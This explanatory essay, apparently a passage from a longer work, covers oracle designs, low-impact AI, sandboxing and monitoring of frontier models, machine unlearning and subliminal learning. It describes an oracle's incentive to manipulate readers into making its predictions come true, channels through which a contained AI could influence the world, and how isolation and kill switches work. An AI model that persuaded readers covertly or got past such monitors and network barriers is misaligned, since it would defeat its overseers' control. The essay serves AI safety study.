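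Their "counterfactual oracle" earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. In a small, random share of episodes, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle's accuracy. In all other episodes, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone sees what it wrote. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

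Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hidden episodes "erasures", but the scoring system has to keep the answer. The answer needs to stay secret only until the scoring is over, so a transistor imprint that someone reads a year later does no harm. Heat can show that the machine was busy, but it doesn't reveal the answer.

Researchers tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. For example, a company might make a profit of 6 if the prediction stays hidden. If people see the prediction, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so publishing a prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were published, because the design makes it predict what would happen without publication.

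Suppose some hidden answers leak before the outcome is known, and investors react as if the answer had been published. If the score is based on squared error, the oracle's best prediction changes as follows.

| Share of hidden answers that leak | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 |
| 1% | 6.01 |
| 10% | 6.08 |
| 50% | 6.62 |
| 100% | 10.50 |

A prediction of 10.5 is self-fulfilling, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Rare leaks have little effect because a distorted number loses points whenever it stays hidden.

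An oracle's explanations are harder to keep honest than its numbers. Suppose the oracle adds an explanation that the scoring system ignores. An honest answer scores 60 points out of 100 on average, because profits are hard to predict. If the oracle gives the same number with an explanation that persuades investors to make it come true, it still averages 60 when the answer stays hidden, but scores 100 when the answer leaks. Persuasion gains the oracle nothing if hidden answers never leak, but if one in 1,000 does, the average rises to 60.04 and the oracle has an incentive to influence readers. An operator who can't rule out leaks should therefore accept only numbers or choices from a fixed list.

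Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as yes and no. But two oracles that each give a 5-bit answer can deliver 10 bits together, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding one answer before asking for the next.

People can also undermine the counterfactual design by what they do after an erasure. A user who didn't get an answer may ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking again.

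*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) analyses the design as a diagram of causes and effects and finds that the incentive disappears because the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents a version in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. No real answer has to stay hidden, so none can leak, but the predictions are only as good as the AI's model of a world where nobody reads them.

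### An AI that changes almost nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an AI that loses points for making the world different from one in which nobody switched it on. It tries to maximize

u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R is the penalty for its impact and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. To give the comparison a definite meaning, the signal that starts the AI passes through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the likely future if the signal got through with the likely future if it did not. This is the run-or-idle test with a coin that nearly always lands on "run". The AI also sits in a sealed box, which is there to stop people from noticing that it is on and reacting to that fact.

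Comparing the two worlds particle by particle would be useless, because switching the AI on moves particles whatever it does next, and those differences spread. D would be 1 whether the AI answered one question or took over the world, so a penalty based on D couldn't steer it towards harmless actions.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of large-scale facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these facts match. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is

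R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if on) − P(V if off)|.

The AI's own electricity use can't be among the facts, but the county's can if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Using probabilities also allows for accidents. If the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, it may tip a very close election, but nobody could have predicted which way, so the probabilities barely change.

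This formula would detect an AI that forced the world into one particular state, but it can miss other large changes. Suppose that without the AI, the world is equally likely to end up with any of a trillion sets of values, and the AI moves it to a different trillion, again all equally likely. R is then only one trillionth, although D is 1. Using D as the penalty can give harmless changes a large penalty, because tiny shifts in thousands of independent facts can add up to a D close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" formulas could work but don't settle on one.

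They also consider measuring how hard the AI is to detect. An ideal observer looks at a growing random sample of facts about the future until they are, on average, ten times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If the AI shifts each fact by 0.05 standard deviations, this takes about 920 facts, and if it shifts each by 0.005, about 92,000. (As printed, their R is the size of this sample, which grows as the AI becomes less detectable, so it would have to be inverted to work as a penalty.)

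Any useful answer is itself a trace, so Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest solution exempts the answer from the penalty. If the AI is off, another device sends a random message, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message was sent. This discourages the AI from acting in other ways, but they stress that it does nothing to make the message safe.

A more cautious version exempts only a result that could have happened anyway. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does best, the operator announces it. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI chose the winner with worlds in which the random device did, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

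Two of the problems Armstrong and Levinstein list are still serious. The AI calculates its own penalty, so a mistake in how it estimates probabilities could make a large impact look small. And many such AIs could together change the world a great deal, even if each changes it very little.

### Which traces matter

The faint traces left after a wipe are a poor way for an AI system to influence anything, because they hold very little data and someone has to find them, decode them and act on them.

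| Route | Data it can carry | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heat left in a cloud chip | 1 bit per chip | The same chip within a few minutes |
| Transistor imprint | 64 bits after 200 hours, in the tests on cloud chips | The same chip, a plan of its circuit and hours of measurements |
| A page of text | About 24,000 bits | A reader |
| A fast network link | A billion bits per second | Another computer |

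Secrets are different because even a short one can be valuable. A 256-bit key can unlock a whole disk or a cryptographic box, and an attacker who wants it will bring the equipment needed to recover it. Operators should worry about imprints and cold memory chips wherever a machine has held keys or private data. To limit what an AI can do to the world, they should start with its network links and the answers people read.

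The deeper physical limits on erasure matter even less for containment. Nobody can read the records that would take an inspection of the whole world to recover, so those records influence no one. They would matter only to a low-impact AI that measured its impact by comparing worlds particle by particle.

Human memory is a more practical limit. A system like Lacuna can remove a session from the host computer, but not from the memory of the person who read the AI's answer. If the answer persuaded that person to do something, wiping the machine afterward doesn't undo the persuasion.

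Wiping stops an AI from leaving notes for its next run, as Lampson's memoryless rule requires. But if the operator reloads the same weights, the next run starts with the same abilities and tendencies. Removing something that training put into the weights is a different task, called machine unlearning.

### How OpenAI isolates its models

Current practice roughly follows these priorities. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company gave a fuller account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞 2026) describes that account in detail.

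During research, three layers separate a model from the outside world. A sandbox limits what the model is allowed to do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models test these barriers continually. It has concluded that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, so it also monitors everything its frontier models produce during research. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

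A central control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system fails. A gigabit link could carry 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, so a stop order can't replace cutting the link beforehand.

None of these measures depends on wiping the machine afterwards. Monitoring makes erasure harder, because it creates records that investigators will want to keep.

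The isolation is also temporary. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. By then, the model's output is in the company's code and its employees' memories, and wiping the computer that ran the model would not remove it from either.

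## Can a trained model forget as if it had never learned?

Deleting a person's record from a company's files does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Machine unlearning aims to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the record. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give companies a legal reason to want this, because they let people demand that a company erase their data. Developers also hope to use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from models.

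### The run-or-idle test for a model

For a model, "ran" means the operator trained it on a dataset that included the record and then unlearned the record. "Idle" means the operator trained it on the same dataset without the record. The unlearning left no trace in the model if an inspector who receives one of the two models can only guess which one it is.

The starting weights and the order of the training data are usually random, so the same data can produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact, and D is 0, if it produces every possible model with the same probability as training without the record would.

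Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, usually expressed with two error parameters, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The first parameter limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and the second allows for rare exceptions. Together they cap D at (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). The table shows the cap when δ is too small to matter.

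| ε | Largest possible D | Inspector's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95% |

Differential privacy uses the same formula to limit how much any one record can affect a model in the first place. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this can't replace exact unlearning, which would require setting both parameters to zero. No record could then affect the model, so the model could not learn anything.

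### Retraining one piece of a model

The simplest exact method is to discard the model and train a new one without the record. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). In their main experiments it works as follows:

1. The operator splits the data into 20 parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. The operator divides each shard into 50 slices. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the operator saves its weights before adding each new slice.
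3. To answer a question, the 20 models vote.
4. To unlearn a record, the operator finds the one model that trained on it, goes back to the weights saved just before the record's slice was added, and continues from there without the record.

Suppose training on all the data takes 100 hours. Retraining one shard's model from the beginning takes 5 hours. If the record is in the last slice, the operator repeats only the final stage, which takes about 12 minutes. The average retraining time over all slices is 3.4 hours, so most of the time saved comes from the shards.

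The advantage shrinks when many people ask for deletion, because their records are in different shards. Eighteen requests, for example, affect about 12 of the 20 shards on average.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
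| Recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet models lost so much accuracy because each saw only a twentieth of the data for a difficult task. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but SISA cannot remove anything learned from those images.

The operator must also destroy the old model and any saved weights that the record influenced. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* demonstrates an attack that extracts removed data by comparing a language model's outputs before and after exact unlearning. A simple average has the same weakness. If ten employees earn $52,000 on average and the remaining nine earn $50,000 after one is removed, anyone who has both averages can calculate that the missing employee earned $70,000, which neither average reveals alone. An inspector who kept a copy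 of the old model can learn more than one who sees only the new model, even if the new model passes the run-or-idle test perfectly.

### The same weights from different data

A person who asks for deletion usually has to take the company's word that it happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no one can tell from the new weights whether the deletion happened, because other data could have produced the same weights.

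Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. The training program calculates a change to the weights for each example in a batch, then applies the average of these changes. Two different batches can have almost the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5.

A dishonest company could fake a deletion if it has a log of every training batch and of the weights after each step. It leaves the model unchanged and finds each step whose batch included the record it claims to have deleted. In the log, it replaces that batch with another that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. An auditor who repeats a step from the altered log gets nearly the logged weights, and has to accept a difference as small as the chips' rounding errors.

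Thudi and colleagues call this forging and tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They picked training steps that had used a particular image, drew many random batches without that image, and kept the batch that most closely reproduced the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about one part in a million on their distance measure. The difference stayed below one in ten thousand even when they drew batches only from a fixed set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. Large batches are easier to forge because their averages vary less.

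These experiments forged single steps in a very small network, and Thudi and colleagues accept that a stricter check might detect the forgery. Two histories that could produce the same weights also may not be equally likely to do so. In the thermometer example, a warm reading was possible after an idle period but twice as likely after a run. Weights can likewise be evidence that a model trained on a record, but a company can always say that they came from other data.

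An auditor therefore needs to check how the company produced the model. Thudi and colleagues suggest *verifiable computation*, which proves that a stated program ran on stated data. This isn't enough alone, because a company could find a forged batch first and then run the verified program on it. The auditor also needs some control over the data. For example, the company could commit to a dataset that excludes the record, and the auditor could then choose a random training order. This would stop the company from searching for convenient batches.

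Shavit's plan for inspecting training runs has a similar weakness. If inspectors repeat the training between two checkpoints and get the expected weights, they know that the declared data could have produced those weights, but not that the developer used that data.

### Removed knowledge can return quickly

Retraining a large language model for every deletion would cost too much, so developers adjust the existing weights instead. They often want to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They use a "forget set" of examples from that subject and a "retain set" of examples of what the model should still do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common methods:

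- Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.
- Maximizing entropy trains it to treat every possible next word as equally likely when it sees text from the forget set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the network's internal signals in a random direction when it processes such text.

They also asked whether an ideal version of this approach would remove the knowledge. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, the "idle" case, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical.

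Finally, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the model that had never seen it. The same happened in arithmetic with a model that first learned all four operations and then imitated one that had never learned to multiply or divide. An inspector could easily tell the imitating model from the one it imitates by briefly training both, but would find almost no difference by only asking them questions.

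Other work also suggests that changing a model's behaviour can leave its knowledge in place. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a little further training often restores the original behaviour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should check the weights for leftover knowledge, because behavioural tests can miss it.

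### Moving what remains to a new network

Lee and colleagues found a way to remove much of the knowledge that stays hidden in a model's weights after unlearning. They use distillation, training a new network with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns the behaviour shown in those outputs without inheriting the old weights, which are discarded.

With all three unlearning methods, the new networks relearned the removed subject much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated. Some were almost as slow as a model trained from scratch without the subject. How well distillation protects against relearning depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned by maximizing entropy still solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. The model unlearned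 with RMU solved 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave less protection.

Training an entirely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights without replacing them completely, and then repairs the model by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. A larger α removes the hidden knowledge more thoroughly, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one fully retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed.

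UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed the model's relearning of biological and hacking knowledge, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

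### Filtering the data before training

If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model has nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, to test how well this filtering works for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their strong filter removed about 8% of the main training data by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. A gentler version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. This experiment shows that a rough automatic filter can require little computation, even though Lee and colleagues say that labeling all of a model's training data is often infeasible. However, such a filter also discards harmless documents.

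The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Measuring their knowledge of dangerous biology was harder, because always choosing the longest answer in the standard four-choice test scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

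The team then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of biology papers for about 10,000 steps, which took roughly 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid those added safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

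A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. A method that disrupts the network's internal signals on such topics prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or together, worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

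Filtering may also remove less than developers hope if a model can learn the same skill in other ways. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

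Some of the hacking skill probably remains. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a model that can find a flaw in order to fix it already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also writes that Moonshot's new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stages of training. Filtering those stages cannot remove what the base had already learned. Maier adds that Moonshot promised at the launch to publish the weights by 4 November, and once they are public, anyone can try to train a missing skill back in.

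### Unlearning can leave its own trace

Unlearning can leave evidence that something was removed, just as zeros do in a memory that should hold random data. Suppose a developer trains a model so heavily to avoid the right answers on a subject that it gets only 5 of 100 four-choice questions right. Random guessing would get about 25. A score of 5 is more than four standard deviations below that, which suggests that the model still contains information about which answers are right.

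Signs of unlearning can also appear in answers about other subjects. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to tell an unlearned language model from its original version. They asked both versions the same questions, some about dangerous knowledge and some general, and turned each answer into a list of numbers that the classifier used to identify which version had written it. A second test used the language model's internal signals just before it chose each word.

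*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports detection rates, given in the table, that varied with the model and the unlearning method. The two methods were RMU and NPO. NPO trains the model to move away from its original answers on the forgotten subject.

| Model | Unlearning method | What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | Answers on any subject | 99–100% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | General answers | 54% |
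| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | General answers | 79% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | General answers | 96% |
| All models tested | RMU | Internal signals, general questions | Generally above 90% |

The 54% result is close to guessing, but if the small advantage is real and the errors are independent, an inspector who took a majority vote over about 1,000 answers would be right 99.4% of the time. The classifier had to train on both general questions and questions about the forgotten subject. When it trained only on questions about the forgotten subject, its accuracy on Llama's answers to general questions fell from 79% to 52%.

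Chen and colleagues compared each unlearned model with its original, while the run-or-idle test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. A retrained model would also differ from the original in some ways, so these figures do not measure D for the run-or-idle test. They do show that someone who knows the original model can often tell that a developer has altered it.

An inspector may be able to find out what the developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) studied 258 unlearned models in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* and identified the forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. In a student version of the study, Mou explains that this requires access to the weights. Tests based only on how well the model predicted each example did barely better than chance. Unlearning therefore reveals the most about the removed data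 when anyone can download the model's weights.

### When a model has already taught another

A model can influence other models through its outputs, and this influence can remain after the developer deletes it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an unusual form of this, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
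2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The results never mention cats.
3. They train a "student" model on these numbers alone.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It sometimes answers that it loves cats, and may add a cat pun.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B. The numbers contain no mentions of cats, so searching for them would not prevent the effect.

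Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. This helps explain how distillation can fail to transfer knowledge in one case and pass on a hidden trait in another. Lee and colleagues' new network started from random weights, while the cat-loving student started from the same weights as its teacher. Training the student to produce the teacher's numbers probably moved its weights toward the teacher's, which also affected how it talked about animals.

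The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights fixed and adjusting a small set of extra ones. If that is right, student models trained in other ways may not inherit such traits. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models, so outside researchers cannot easily check this explanation for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

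Subliminal learning makes complete deletion difficult. If a company destroys every copy of a model's weights to remove an unwanted trait, the trait may survive in a second model that has the same base and was trained on data the first one generated. To be sure of removing the trait, the company would have to find every model trained on those data and retrain each one without them. SISA can identify which shard contains a given record, but it cannot track outputs that have left the company, and a list of numbers does not show which model generated it.
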